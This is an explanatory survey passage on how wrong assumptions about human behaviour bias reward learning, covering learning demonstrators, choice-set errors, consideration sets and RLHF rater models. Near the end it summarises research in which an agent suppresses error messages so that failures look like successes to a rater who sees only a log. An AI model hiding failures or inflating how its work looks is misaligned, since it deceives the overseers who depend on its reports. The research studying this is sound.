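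The guarantee no longer holds if we assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward they lose per choice goes to zero. Someone who always picks the same café might love it and hate the other one, or might like both equally, and the machine can't work out which, however much data it has. The machine can still make good decisions by copying the person's most recent choice. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss is then at most 1 more than the person's. But if the favourite café closes, the machine won't know how to rank the other options.

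The simulations by Giles and Chan are less reassuring, because the observer's probability for the true reward hardly rose. However, the theorem assumes that learners explore enough to settle on good behaviour, and the learners in these simulations were not guaranteed to do so.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) simulated people using five different learning strategies to choose among four slot machines with unknown odds. An observer assumed these people were well informed but occasionally careless. For three of the five strategies, after watching only five choices, it did worse than if it had relied on its prior. It scored worst on a strategy that researchers use to model human behaviour.

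In another experiment, trained assistants could overrule the person's choices in a game of 50 rounds. When the person played the slot machine with the best record so far, apart from occasional random choices, an assistant with the correct model of this strategy raised the total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed the person was well informed lowered it by 3.95. When the person followed a strategy modelled on human behaviour, the assistant with the wrong assumption still raised the reward by 1.28, compared with 2.43 for the one with the correct model.

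The error does not always fade once an assistant starts acting. Chan and colleagues prove that if a person always picks the option with the best record, and an assistant always picks the option the person has chosen most often, they can get stuck on a worse option forever. The person never gets the experience that would change their mind, so the assistant keeps overrating the option that looked good early on.

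A person who is learning can also reveal things that an expert can't. In an example from Giles and Chan, pressing either of two buttons produces an apple or a banana at random. An expert has no reason to prefer one button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and then presses the same button again probably likes apples. Giles and Chan also simulated a learner with four possible rewards that differed only by potential shaping, so an expert's behaviour couldn't distinguish them. With β = 5, a machine that had the correct model of the learning process became almost certain of the true reward within 500 trajectories.

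People who learn quickly soon abandon bad options, so it is hard to tell how bad those options are. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a person tries an option n times on average, the worst-case error in its estimated value is at least 1/(16√n). Estimating the values also requires knowing how the person learns, because counting their choices isn't enough. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) shows how to infer the person's beliefs about the options with less knowledge of how they learn, but those beliefs may be wrong, and the inference works only while the person is still exploring.

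Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model confirmation bias as a tendency to perceive a bad experience as a good one, which gets stronger as the person becomes more confident in an option. They prove that such a person may stay with a worse option for ever, but not how likely this is. If this happens, a machine that waits for the person's choices to settle before inferring their reward will overrate whichever option they believed in at the start.

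Biechy and colleagues also consider a simpler bias that doesn't depend on beliefs. Suppose one café is good on 80% of visits and another on 50%, but the person remembers half of their bad visits as good. The cafés will seem good to them on 90% and 75% of visits, and they will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if these figures were correct. A machine that learns only from these choices will therefore underestimate the difference between the cafés, and more choices of the same kind won't correct the error.

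### People who teach on purpose

A person who knows a machine is watching may choose actions that make their preferences obvious. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call such a person pedagogic, and someone who simply pursues their own reward literal. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

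Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that grass is allowed, and sees the person use the pavement. If it assumes a literal person, the probability drops to a third. If it assumes a pedagogic person, the probability drops to zero, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person wasn't teaching. The opposite mistake, taking a teacher literally, only leaves the robot less sure than it could be. In this example, more demonstrations can correct both errors. A single walk on the grass shows that it is allowed, and if a teacher keeps to the pavement five times, the probability falls to 3% even for a robot that assumes a literal person.

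Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly assuming a teacher is never the cheaper mistake. Let U be the shared payoff, H₀ and H₁ the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ robots with the matching assumptions. Then

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The right inequality holds because a robot does best when its model of the human is correct. The left inequality assumes that teaching doesn't harm the literal robot's performance, so the result doesn't cover people who teach badly.

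They then tested this using demonstrations by 60 real people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gave eight possible rewards. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration, and also earned that person's points.

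As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot, which expected people to teach, did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot even did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the teachers, although this difference was not significant. One reason may be that only 70% of the teachers fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, which was not enough to explain the result.

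The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' behaviour better, so better prediction does not guarantee better inference. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with nine observations whose true explanations are known. One model of human behaviour makes the data four times as probable as another does, but gives the true explanations a joint probability of 12.5%, compared with 14.8% under the other (after correcting an error in one exponent).

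The experiment may still make literal interpretation look safer than it is. Teachers often looped over tiles to show that they were safe. None of the eight possible rewards gave points for stepping on a tile, so the literal robot could not infer that teachers enjoyed doing this. With a more flexible reward function, the robot might well have inferred that the person likes walking in circles on orange tiles, and more demonstrations of the same kind would have made it more confident.

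## What if the learner is wrong about which options the person had?

A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, plainly wrapped pack on the same shelf that contains more peanuts. A robot that counts both packs as options concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues use this example to introduce choice set misspecification, where the learner is wrong about which options the person was choosing among. The shopper may weigh up the packs they see without any bias.

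Suppose the cheap pack is worth 2 units more to the shopper than the flashy one, and the learner considers only this reward and the reverse, in which the flashy pack is worth 2 units more. With β = 1, the learner's model gives a flashy purchase a probability of 0.12 under the true reward and 0.88 under the reversed one. Each flashy purchase therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward by about 7.4, so five purchases take the odds from even to about 22,000 to one.

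The same error can occur if the shopper overlooks the cheap pack only some of the time. If they notice it on 30% of visits and choose Boltzmann-rationally when they do, they buy it on 26% of visits. In the best-fitting reward, the flashy pack is then worth about 1 unit more than the cheap one. The learner ranks the two packs correctly only if the shopper notices the cheap one on at least 57% of visits.

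### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Let C_H be the options the person really had and C_R the options the learner thinks they had. The person picks an option from C_H, but the learner applies the Boltzmann-rational model as if the person had picked it from C_R. The mistake affects the result only through the sum in the model's denominator, which runs over C_R instead of C_H. If the person does something that isn't in C_R, the learner can detect the mistake, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on a safe policy. They study the cases in which the person's choice is in both sets, so the learner gets no such warning.

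They sort these cases into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person could have chosen the best option across both lists, and B if only the learner's list contains it. The number shows whether the learner's list leaves out real options (1), adds false ones (2), or does both (3). The examples below use the taxi driver.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| A1 | The driver compares five routes, and the learner knows only three of them, including the best |
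| A2 | The driver takes the best route, and the learner thinks they also rejected a farm track they have never heard of |
| A3 | Both know the best route, but only the driver knows a certain alley and only the learner knows the farm track |
| B2 | The learner knows all the driver's routes, plus a new tunnel that is better than any of them |
| B3 | Only the learner knows the tunnel, and only the driver knows the alley |

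There is no class B1, because if the learner's list contains only some of the person's options, it can't include a better option that the person lacked. The peanut shopper belongs to B2.

### One demonstration in a gridworld

In experiments from 2020, Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing four 20-by-20 grids from one corner to a goal worth 2 in the opposite corner. The person showed one path, the best in their choice set. From that path, the learner had to infer how much the person minded lava and extra steps. Each class was tested with six random pairs of choice sets in each grid, for a total of 24 runs per class.

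Regret in this experiment doesn't measure the distance from perfect behaviour. It compares the learner with another one that saw the same path and knew the person's real choice set:

regret = true return with the correct choice set − true return with the assumed one

A regret of zero therefore means the wrong choice set did no extra harm, even if both learners chose badly. Regret can also be negative, because a wrong choice set sometimes leads to a better decision.

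| Class | Reported effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
| B3 | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to the learner's decision. The mean for B3 is high because a few runs had very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which is half the total for all 24 runs, and without it the mean would be about 1.07. That is still well above the mean for B2, but 24 runs are too few to tell how large the difference is.

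B3 is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst option on the learner's list. In one example, the person dislikes both lava and long walks but has only two paths to choose from, both long and full of lava. They pick the one with slightly less lava. The learner's list leaves out the path they rejected and includes shorter paths with less lava, so the learner concludes that the person likes lava and long walks. When the rejected path is also on the list, as in B2, the learner still thinks the person likes long walks but correctly infers that they dislike lava. Freedman and colleagues point out that in B2 the choice can't be the worst on the list if the person had at least two options. The peanut shopper had only one, which is why the learner infers the opposite of what the shopper prefers.

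The results for A1 and A2 are mirror images because swapping the two choice sets in an A1 run produces an A2 run. Let R(C, c) be the true return that a learner earns if it assumes choice set C and sees choice c. If the real set is X and the learner assumes Y, then

regret = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if each mistake is as likely as its reverse and the person would choose the same option from either set. Under that second condition, swapping the person's actual options with the ones the learner assumes changes only the sign of the regret. The result doesn't help a developer whose lists of options are always too short, because the runs in which a list that is too long improves the decision never occur.

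A list of options that is too long can help the learner when the person has chosen the best option. The driver would prefer the best route to the farm track, so the learner is right to conclude this even though the driver never compared the two. A learner that thinks the person had only one option learns nothing from their choice, so confidence should usually grow with the length of the list. Yet the experiment reports too little confidence for A2. Freedman and colleagues may have reversed the sign of their confidence measure.

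They also tested a more realistic mistake in a fifth grid. People may take the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey and consider only paths that finish there. The learner treats the goal as one feature among several, so its list of options includes a path that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. This path is the best under the person's own reward, but the person never thinks of it and instead shows a long path through lava. The learner then infers a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.666.

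### Repeating the demonstration

The experiments show what happens after one demonstration, but we can work out the effect of repeating it. The simulated person always picks the best path available, so they would show the same path every time. If L(θ) is the probability the learner's model gives to that path under reward parameters θ, then after n repetitions

P(θ | n demonstrations) ∝ P(θ) · L(θ)ⁿ

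Suppose the learner starts with equal probabilities for three rewards, and one demonstration changes them to 50%, 30% and 20%. After five identical demonstrations they are 92%, 7% and 1%, and after ten the leading reward has 99.4%. Repeating the demonstration only makes the learner more confident in the reward that was most likely after the first one, even if that reward is wrong.

The learner's decisions can still get worse. After one demonstration, it acts on an average of the three rewards, so the 20% probability it gives to a reward under which lava is very harmful may be enough to keep it away from lava. After ten demonstrations, that reward has almost no influence. In the B3 example, the learner would become practically certain that the person likes lava.

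A demonstration in a new situation can correct the mistake, even though repeating the old one can't. If the shopper visits a shop where the cheap pack is at eye level and buys it, the odds move by a factor of 7.4 towards the truth.

### Is it safer to list too many options or too few?

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a long list of options, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee upright. The person is clumsy, and even their best attempt spills three quarters of the cup.

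Suppose the learner compares two rewards, one in which the person loses 1 unit for spilling a whole cup of coffee and one in which they gain 1 unit. The person spills 75% of the coffee on each attempt, and β is 5. If the learner's list of options is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, each attempt multiplies the odds that the person likes spilling by about 12. If the list contains only the options the person really had, 75 and 100%, each attempt multiplies the odds that they dislike spilling by about 3.5. Five attempts therefore favour the wrong reward by about 270,000 to one with the longer list, and the right reward by about 500 to one with the correct list.

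Jonnavittula and Losey prove their results for people who always choose their best available option. Under that assumption, adding an option to the learner's list of the person's options can only rule out rewards. Including options the person didn't have therefore makes the learner overconfident, and at worst certain of the wrong reward. If the list omits options the person did have, the learner is underconfident and at worst learns nothing.

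One recommendation for B3 is to add the options that the person rejected, and the other is to remove the ones they never had. Adding options is fairly safe if the person was able to do what they wanted. If they weren't, every option on the learner's list that was unavailable to them and better than their choice counts as evidence against their true reward. A long list of options is therefore riskier when the person is a beginner with a joystick than when they are an expert.

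A learner also can't rely on people to show everything they can do, because people don't deliberately demonstrate their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over at least once in 50 demonstrations. Their algorithm instead builds a choice set from the person's demonstrations and simpler or noisier versions of them. This assumes the person's attempts are close to the limit of their ability.

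### The red bus and the blue bus

A learner can know every option and still go wrong by counting the same one twice. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about the colour and still drives half the time. But if the learner counts red and blue buses as separate options, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that someone who likes all three equally will drive only a third of the time. To explain the extra driving, the learner infers that the car is worth log 2 (about 0.69) units more than either bus. With ten colours of bus, the difference would rise to 2.3 units, and watching more journeys would make the learner more confident in this wrong value.

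This happens because the model's ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on their rewards:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β·(r(a) − r(b)))

A new option therefore has to take the same proportion of choices from every existing one. In reality, the blue bus takes passengers only from the red bus.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this is a serious problem for robots, since almost every path a robot arm can take has countless near-copies. There are more of them in open space than in a narrow gap between obstacles. Their remedy divides the weight of each path by its total similarity to all the others:

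P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / Σ s(path, other path), summing over all paths, including itself

Here s measures how similar two paths' features are, using a bell curve. Three identical paths then share the probability that one of them would have had alone.

An experiment tested the idea on 77 people recruited online. One group chose between equally long routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two more routes on the right. The Boltzmann-rational model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, while LESS still predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% did, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. This group had only 37 people, so the result doesn't show that LESS is exactly right. A Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 would infer from the first group that the left route was worth 0.10 less than the right one, and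 from the second that it was worth 0.73 more than each of the right-hand routes.

In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that each model gave better inferences about people who behaved as it assumed. They also found that the Boltzmann-rational model learns too little from a path with many near-copies and too much from an unusual one. In one set of demonstrations, it gave almost no weight to two common paths and assigned very high probability to the reward that the unusual paths suggested. That reward happened to be correct, but it could as easily have been wrong.

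In an experiment by Bobu and colleagues, twelve people physically guided a robot arm carrying a mug, and the researchers repeated each inference with ten different random samples of alternative paths. With one demonstration and up to 100 alternatives, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann-rational model in a task where the arm had to stay away from a laptop. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann-rational model was more consistent. They think a few unusual demonstrations largely determined its conclusions each time. Nobody knew the people's true rewards, so the experiment couldn't show whether the more consistent conclusions were also more accurate.

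Later work found a related fault in rewards learned from comparisons. Each comparison has only two options, but adding near-copies of an option to the dataset changes how often each kind of option appears. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) requires that adding copies change the learned reward by an arbitrarily small amount if the copies are close enough, and proves that the standard method fails this test. The remedy gives less weight to options that resemble many others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this works if people's preferences change only gradually between similar options.

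### How economists detect unseen options

Economists call the options that a person actually thinks about their consideration set. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Charles Manski proposed a general model in 1977 in which each person draws a choice set from an unknown distribution. The probability that someone chooses option j is then

P(j) = Σ π(C) · P(j | C), summing over all choice sets C that contain j

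where π(C) is the probability that C is their choice set. The difficulty is that the data show only the left side. If people rarely buy the cheap peanuts, they may dislike them or may not have seen them.

*What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) shows that price changes can sometimes distinguish between these explanations. In standard models where people consider every option, raising product A's price increases demand for product B by as much as raising B's price by the same amount increases demand for A. This symmetry can fail if a higher price also makes people more attentive.

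Consider people who stay with last year's insurance plan unless something prompts them to compare it with a rival plan. Suppose the rival has 10% of the market. Raising the price of the existing plan by $10 increases the rival's share by 0.8 percentage points, but raising the rival's price by $10 increases the existing plan's share by only 0.5 points. For small price changes, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that

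relative change in attention = (rival's gain − existing plan's gain) / rival's share

In this example, the result is 0.3/10, so the higher price made 3% more people compare plans. Calculating how many people compare plans at all requires another assumption, such as that everyone would do so if their existing plan became expensive enough.

The method also assumes that no unobserved factor affects both people's attention and their tastes. It detects inattention only if attention depends on the features of the products. If a shopper never looks at the bottom shelf, whatever the prices, their choices show no asymmetry, so the method does not detect the inattention.

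To check the method, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each from random selections of ten products, with random prices. More expensive products were more likely to appear on the screen. The table shows the estimated effect of an extra dollar on a product's value to the students.

| What the analysis assumed | Estimated price effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Students could choose from all ten products | −0.054 | 0.003 |
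| Options unknown, inferred by maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 0.028 |
| Options unknown, inferred from asymmetries | −0.157 | 0.029 |
| Options known from the screen | −0.173 | 0.004 |

The analysis that wrongly assumed ten options underestimated the price effect by more than two thirds, because students were shown expensive products more often and so chose them more often. Its estimate was about 40 standard errors from the benchmark of −0.173, which used the real options. It also rated one rarely shown product 1.41 units below the reference product, when students valued it 0.37 units above. The methods that inferred the options had standard errors about ten times as large, but their 95% ranges for the price effect included the benchmark. With the wrong options assumed, these real choices produced a precise but wrong estimate, as the calculated examples did. Adding more choices of the same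 kind would reduce its standard error of 0.003 without bringing the estimate closer to −0.173.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl studied 79,286 people with Medicare prescription drug insurance in the United States, about 94% of whom kept the previous year's plan. If everyone considers every plan, these choices imply that switching costs people the equivalent of $1,224. When the model allows for people overlooking some plans, the estimate falls to $287, and people consider an average of two plans out of about twelve. The two models give different predictions for a proposal to move people automatically to cheaper plans while letting them switch back. If switching cost $1,224, most people would switch back. The model with limited attention predicts large benefits if the policy moves only people who would save at least $300.

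### Giving a range instead of one answer

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume nothing about a person's choice set except its minimum size. If there are five options and the person considered at least three, the one they chose must be among their three favourites, since at most two better ones can be missing. In general, with N options and at least k considered, the choice is among the best N − k + 1. This gives a set of possible preferences instead of a single estimate, though the choices rule out no preferences if people may have considered only one option.

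They applied this to 111,890 American households that had chosen a car insurance deductible, the amount a household pays towards each claim. The options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. Moving from $100 to $200 cut a household's premium by the same amount as moving from $200 to $250. Suppose that amount is $8. For a household that cares only about average cost, $200 is better than $100 if the chance of a claim is below 8%, but better than $250 only if the chance is above 16%. Both can't be true, so $200 is never the best choice for such a household. The same holds for almost every household in the data at any plausible level of caution, yet 15% of households chose $200. Under the paper's model of preferences, at least 76% of households must have been choosing from fewer than five options.

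Barseghyan and colleagues express caution as the amount above the average loss of $100 that a person would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Their range for the average level of caution corresponds to between $62 and $307. Two more specific models of how choice sets arise give much narrower ranges for the same households. The range is $115 to $117 if households draw their options at random, with every set of a given size equally likely, and $211 to $216 if some deductibles are more likely to be considered than others. These two ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong, and the data rule out the model behind the lower one. A researcher who had tried only that model might have taken its $2 range as a sign of a very reliable estimate.

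The wider range also depends on assumptions about preferences. Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for random variation in how much households value each deductible. When the standard deviation of this variation was half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data no longer ruled out that every household cared only about average cost.

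## Does the same problem arise when language models are trained on human comparisons?

The same problem arises, although comparisons remove one source of error. The developer picks the two options and shows both to the person, so the learner has a record of what the person was choosing between. But the learner still needs a model of human behaviour to turn choices into a reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, and the choices of raters, the people who compare answers for AI developers, can depart from it systematically.

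### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores every answer. They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

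The reward model is usually a language model too, with a final layer that outputs a single number. To fit it, developers maximise

Σ log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) ), summing over all comparisons

where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If the features that the model extracts from each answer stay fixed, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Only differences in score matter, since adding 10 to every answer's score changes nothing.

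For a single pair of answers, the calculation is the same as at the motorway fork. If a share p of raters prefer the first answer, the fitted difference converges to log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 when p is 0.8. The standard error after n comparisons is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), or 0.25 after 100 comparisons and 0.025 after 10,000 when p is 0.8. It shrinks at this rate whatever made 80% of the raters choose the first answer.

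The likelihood assumes that all raters have the same reward, that they judge what actually happened, that their errors depend only on the difference in reward, and that each label is independent evidence. When raters compare clips of multi-step behaviour, such as a robot moving, the standard version also assumes that they add up the rewards of the steps they see.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

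Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people add up rewards in this way. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape gives the second clip the lower total reward, yet most people would prefer it.

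They propose that raters judge a clip by its regret, which here means the value that the decisions in the clip threw away. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V\*(start) − [ sum of rewards + V\*(end) ]

where V\* is the value of a state under optimal behaviour. Suppose a taxi is ten minutes from its destination and each minute costs 1 unit. Two minutes of driving towards the destination and two minutes of driving away from it both have a total reward of −2. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the taxi ends up 12 minutes away. With β = 1, a rater who judges by regret prefers the first clip 98% of the time. A learner that assumes summed rewards will conclude that each minute of driving away is 2 units worse than a minute of driving towards the destination.

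With unlimited data, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains, this learner ends up with the optimal advantage function,

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

and then uses it as a reward. This does surprisingly little harm. Q\*(s, a) is the average of the immediate reward plus γ·V\*(next state), so A\* is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*, averaged over the possible outcomes. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay the same. This may be one reason why the summed-reward assumption often works well despite describing people badly, which is the puzzle that the 2023 paper sets out to explain.

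The fitted reward can fail when the environment changes, because V\* depends on the old map. If a bridge closes, the reward still penalises driving away from it, even when that is the only way to the destination. In this respect the learned reward is no better than a copied policy. Adding a constant to the reward of every step also doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so these comparisons can't rule out a constant large enough for the machine to gain reward by circling the block.

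Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from real people about behaviour in a gridworld. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies.

### What raters expect the system to do next

A rater who judges by regret assumes that the system will act perfectly after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) suggest that raters instead imagine a system with particular strengths and weaknesses. For example, a rater who trusts a car will prefer the short road along a cliff, while one who doesn't will prefer the long way round.

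Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads to a position from which the system wins or loses 1 unit. A rater who thinks the system will win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8. If the system actually wins only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.4. With unlimited comparisons between the two actions, the learner becomes certain that the risky action is worth 0.8.

The effect of the rater's false belief depends on how the system uses this number. If raters also compare what happens after the risky action, the learner will score a win at 0.2 and a loss at −1.8. A system that plans ahead adds these to the 0.8 and gets the correct totals of 1 and −1. This is potential shaping again, with the rater's imagined values as Φ, so the false belief cancels out. But a system that simply takes the action with the highest score will take the risky one. Liu and colleagues note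 that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate decision. A chatbot trained this way can't correct a rater's false belief about how the rest of the conversation will go.

For systems that take the highest-scoring action, Dandekar and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the error in the rater's belief about the value of one action. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and a separate entry for every state. With γ = 0.95, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 2 units, and more labels don't reduce it.

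In the simulations, a system that never acted at random earned 7.92 when raters knew this, but only 1.71 when they assumed it acted at random 30% of the time. Accurate beliefs weren't always best. When the system acted at random 10% of the time, it earned 3.11 with raters who thought it never did and 1.47 with raters who knew the actual rate.

They also tested whether beliefs affect real raters' choices. Participants watched a self-driving car either drive well or crash, then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), but neither group differed significantly from a third group that had watched neither video. The analysis covered 138 people and used only the answers they were extremely confident about. The experiment shows that beliefs can influence labels,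 but it didn't measure the effect on a learned reward.

### Raters who want different things

Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates it with a company that asks students to compare a chatbot's answers about applying to college. Most of the students have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families.

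Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 unit by reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is then worth 3.2 units on average. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out. After 10,000 comparisons the standard error is 0.025, so the learner assigns almost all probability to the wrong conclusion that leaving it out is better.

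When there are more than two answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The table shows how this ranking can differ both from a ranking by average value and from what the majority wants.

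| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to B and to C. But B comes first under the Borda count because everyone prefers it to C, and the best-fitting reward puts B about 0.31 above A. If raters had compared only A and B, the best-fitting reward would have put A 0.41 above B. So the learner can become certain of either ranking, depending on which comparisons the developer requests. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that reward models inherit a known fault of the Borda count, which can rank another answer above one that, like A, beats every other answer head to head.

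Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method of processing the same comparisons can fix this in general. Every such method gets the ranking by average value wrong for some group of raters, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. However, the fitted reward does rank answers by average value if the variation between raters follows the same distribution for every answer and that distribution isn't too unusual. The average is also a debatable target, because it lets a few people with extreme preferences outvote everyone else.

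A 2023 experiment used a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers fitted reward models without specifying which standard applied to each pair, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model fitted only to the harmlessness labels gave the harmful answer the higher score for 4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 52% for one fitted only to the helpfulness labels and 25% for one fitted to both. The model fitted to both had more data than the harmlessness model but did much worse on the jailbreaks, because the added labels measured helpfulness instead of harmlessness.

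Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. To match these rates, the first answer would have to score log 2 more than the second, the second log 2 more than the third, and the third log 2 more than the first, which is impossible. The best-fitting reward gives all three the same score, and its predictions stay 0.057 nats per comparison worse than the best possible, however many comparisons the developer collects.

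Dong and colleagues show that this excess loss always splits into two parts:

excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from answers that the reward model can't distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. If the model can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the loss in the example is still 0.057 nats, all of it embedding loss. A more detailed representation doesn't necessarily reduce the loss, because distinguishing all three answers here only turns the embedding loss into agreement cost.

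In tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, among other data, total loss was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size. If a larger representation keeps every distinction made by a smaller one, its best-fitting reward can't have a higher total loss, because the reward could ignore the new distinctions. The extra loss must therefore come from imperfect fitting or from larger representations that lose some of the distinctions made by smaller ones.

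### Raters who see only the log

Raters may also see too little of what the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that installs software while the rater reads only the log. After installing a driver, the agent can stop or try to install a second package. If it tries, it can also suppress the error messages, so that a failure doesn't appear in the log.

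In their example, stopping gives a return of 1, a successful installation 11 and a visible failure −4. Suppose a hidden failure gives −9 and the installation succeeds half the time. When the log contains no mention of the second package, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it stopped. The rater therefore values such a log at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

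| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | 0 |
| Tries, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, hiding errors | 1 | 5.5 |

Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same log entry, unlimited comparisons lead the learner to the right-hand column, so it becomes certain that hiding errors is best. To prevent this, the rater would have to believe there is at least a 50% chance that a silent log hides an error.

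The rater's 10% estimate may be accurate for the training data. If one in ten of the silent logs there came from a hidden failure, a value of 0 is correct on average. But once training on these labels teaches the agent to hide errors, every silent log it produces comes from a hidden failure, and the 10% estimate is no longer accurate.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the resulting policy isn't optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best to raters, the agent makes its work look better than it is, or sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or does both. For example, it might sacrifice value by filling the log with details the rater doesn't want. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

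A correct model of what raters see doesn't always solve the problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learner can infer only an average value for the two cases from the rater's choices. A reward that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed would fit those choices just as well as the true reward. A learner with the correct rater model found the best policy in three of four small simulations where the standard method failed, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

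### How consistent are real raters?

If raters sometimes choose at random, equally often for all answers, the fitted differences in reward between answers mostly shrink. A consistent bias in one direction is more serious. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in PRISM, a dataset where people score answers from language models, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful prompts are.

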